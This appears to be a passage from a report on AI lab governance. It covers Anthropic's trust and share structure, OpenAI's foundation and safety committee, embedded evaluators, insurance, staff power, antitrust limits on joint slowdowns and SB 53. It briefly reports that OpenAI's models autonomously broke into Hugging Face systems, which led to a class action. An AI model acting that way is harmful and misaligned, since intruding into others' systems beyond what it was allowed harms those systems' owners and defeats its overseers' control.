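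### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, though one of those seats needs additional approval. Neither Danone's committee nor the Ben & Jerry's board had this power over the parent company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them elect the other three directors.

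This gives good protection against what happened to Faber. An activist could buy every share available to the public and still lose the vote. The exceptions are narrow. If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the split among ordinary voting shares. Their share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

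The trust gives less protection against the founders. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Employees other than the founders get special shares for this purpose, which carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. But most of the people who could overrule the trust also own ordinary shares. Each founder had about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

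The trustees also can't order a pause. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Apart from the Risk Reports, which need their approval, they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. If the trust thought a model was too dangerous to release next week, it would have to persuade the board to stop the chief executive, or replace directors who refused. These powers are better suited to correcting a company's direction over several years than to settling a dispute about one release.

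Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good body for general governance but not for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and an astrophysicist. They may judge management well but still have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a safety test was any good. Sharma says outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and throughout any lawsuit.

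OpenAI gives an outside body more direct power to stop a release. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint or remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Altman or someone designated in his place still makes the first decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

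| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The trust chooses four and the founders three | The foundation chooses all of them |
| Who normally decides whether a model is safe to release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated alternative |
| Who else can stop a release? | The board, which the trust can influence through its directors | The foundation's safety committee |
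| What could weaken that check? | Founders and employees can together overrule the trust | Many foundation directors also sit on the company's board |

Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on the boards of both OpenAI's foundation and the company, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, can observe the company's board but not vote there.

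OpenAI's non-profit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A later review found that the dispute was about trust and not AI safety, so the episode didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But the directors had complete legal authority and still couldn't make their decision last, because the staff could leave and take much of the company's value with them.

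Suppliers can also pressure a lab without voting power. Google owns about 13% of Anthropic in non-voting shares, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner reports that $10 billion of Google's financing was still available after the share sale. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it might lose access to some of this money just when its sales were falling. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contracts to pressure Anthropic.

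A company also needs enough money to survive a pause, as Sharma argues. He recommends that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic could afford a delay of that length, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and even on the pessimistic estimate three months would cost $6.8 billion. But it also had $70.7 billion of contractual payments due within a year, mostly for computing power. It made those commitments expecting its revenue to grow, so a much longer pause could leave it owing payments that it had planned to cover with sales.

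### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR the kind of access its employees have. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a separately agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these evaluators can publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

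Outside review may help prevent the silence that protected companies after they missed their climate targets, because a lab can't drop a promise as quietly if outsiders are reading its internal documents and may write about them. But even a short delay in publication could matter a great deal if the report concerned a model about to launch. Readers also can't judge whether a redaction was narrow without knowing what it removed.

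Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can only report what it finds, and the labs gave it access voluntarily and might not renew that access.

Even official examiners don't always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had found many of the problems, but their superiors had been slow to force the bank to fix them. Embedded evaluators could be just as perceptive and have even less effect, unless a board, a regulator or customers act on what they publish.

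### Pay, insurance and staff

Companies can also pay executives to meet safety targets. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would base part of its top executives' pay on security, after state-backed hackers broke into email accounts it hosted. But boards tend to choose easy targets. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, found that only 2% of the large US companies that disclosed their results missed all the environmental and social targets in their executives' pay plans, compared with 22% that missed all their financial targets.

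A safety bonus would also mean little to Anthropic's founders. Each has $20 billion of shares, so each gains $200 million from a 1% rise in the share price, far more than any likely bonus. Paying for safety might work better with less senior staff, for instance if the managers responsible for a launch lost no money when the safety team delayed it.

Insurers have a financial reason to check how careful a company is if they have to pay for its accidents. American nuclear power is a useful model. The law requires each operator to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor, so each has a stake in the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspectorate, whose ratings can affect what operators pay for insurance.

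In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, because they couldn't estimate the losses. An insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect it. Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

Courts could make AI accidents more expensive even without insurance. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the company isn't excused because the models acted autonomously. If they win, labs will have a clearer reason to pay for monitoring, though damages beyond what a lab can pay still wouldn't strengthen that reason.

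Employees are often better placed than insurers or courts to notice a problem early. The events of 2023 at OpenAI show how much power employees have at an AI lab, but also that they may use it to keep a popular leader rather than support the board. Many of them expected to sell shares at a high price, and a long crisis would have put that sale at risk.

Employees who object to their company's conduct also need to be able to say so. Until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. SB 53 now protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but nobody has to act on their reports. Duball cites a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident.

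### Rules that bind every rival

Under all of these arrangements, one company bears a cost that its rivals may avoid. A joint rule can make the same safeguard much cheaper. Suppose that delaying a new model for a month costs a lab $100 million because customers postpone some of their spending. If its rival releases a model in the meantime, the lab loses another $400 million because some customers switch. A board willing to lose $200 million for safety would refuse to wait alone, at a cost of $500 million, but would accept a rule that made both labs wait.

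In this example, the rule lets both boards act on the commitment to safety they already had, without making either more committed. This is why a company might sincerely campaign for a law and refuse to follow it before it passes. The rule has to cover every serious competitor, though, because if a third lab can release its model during the delay, the two that obey will still lose customers.

Companies must also face consequences for abandoning the rule, as the collapse of the banks' climate alliance showed. In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an agreement at the White House that was weak by that standard. The agreement, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, holds every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the part of the text reproduced in Tom's Hardware's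 *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

The signatories promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and to keep the models from hacking other systems, and a team with the power to make sure those controls work. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to have an independent board committee review internal reports. Duball reports that the agreement had no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". It may still help a safety team justify its budget, but it does little to reassure a board worried about a less careful rival, because the rival would lose almost nothing by ignoring it.

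Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Margaret Stewart had told Facebook's designers much the same in 2018. Huang was speaking in front of a president who opposes regulation, and his claim also supports that position. If safety and profit never conflict, companies don't need a law to make them choose safety. Arguing that safety is profitable can therefore weaken support for the rules that would keep a safety programme going after it stopped being profitable.

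Labs could try to write stricter joint rules themselves, but competition law makes that risky. On 12 September, the leaders of four labs publicly endorsed slower development. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

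US law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the labs made one, because companies can say similar things on the same day without having agreed on anything. The lawsuit could still discourage the labs from making a real agreement, which would be much easier to prove. Good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it couldn't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A pact to slow AI development would rest on a very similar argument.

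Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right. Labs can probably share test methods without much legal risk, but an agreement to delay products is closer to what antitrust law forbids. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered a question about this opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. A law requiring every lab to wait would avoid the problem, because Congress would be imposing the delay rather than the labs agreeing to it among themselves.

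### Poor standards and large firms

A binding rule can also make companies keep doing the wrong thing. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength, because AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to know which standards are best. Anthropic's experience gives his view some support. The company wrote its own thresholds with far more technical knowledge than a legislature has, yet within three years it considered several of them ambiguous or badly aimed. Anthropic could rewrite its policy in a few months, but the same mistakes in a law might have lasted a decade.

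Gallagher accepts that lawmakers shouldn't write technical standards but thinks the labs have shown that they shouldn't either. She points to accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that the government set the results it wants and license private bodies to work out how labs should achieve them. These bodies could adapt faster than Congress could. But Clark co-founded Anthropic, and labs might choose whichever body was most lenient, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings on mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

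Rules can also help the biggest companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Google, the largest of them, gained market share.

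SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That spares small companies the paperwork, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's abilities would identify dangerous models more accurately, but regulators would then have to test small companies' models, and the delay would hurt those companies most.
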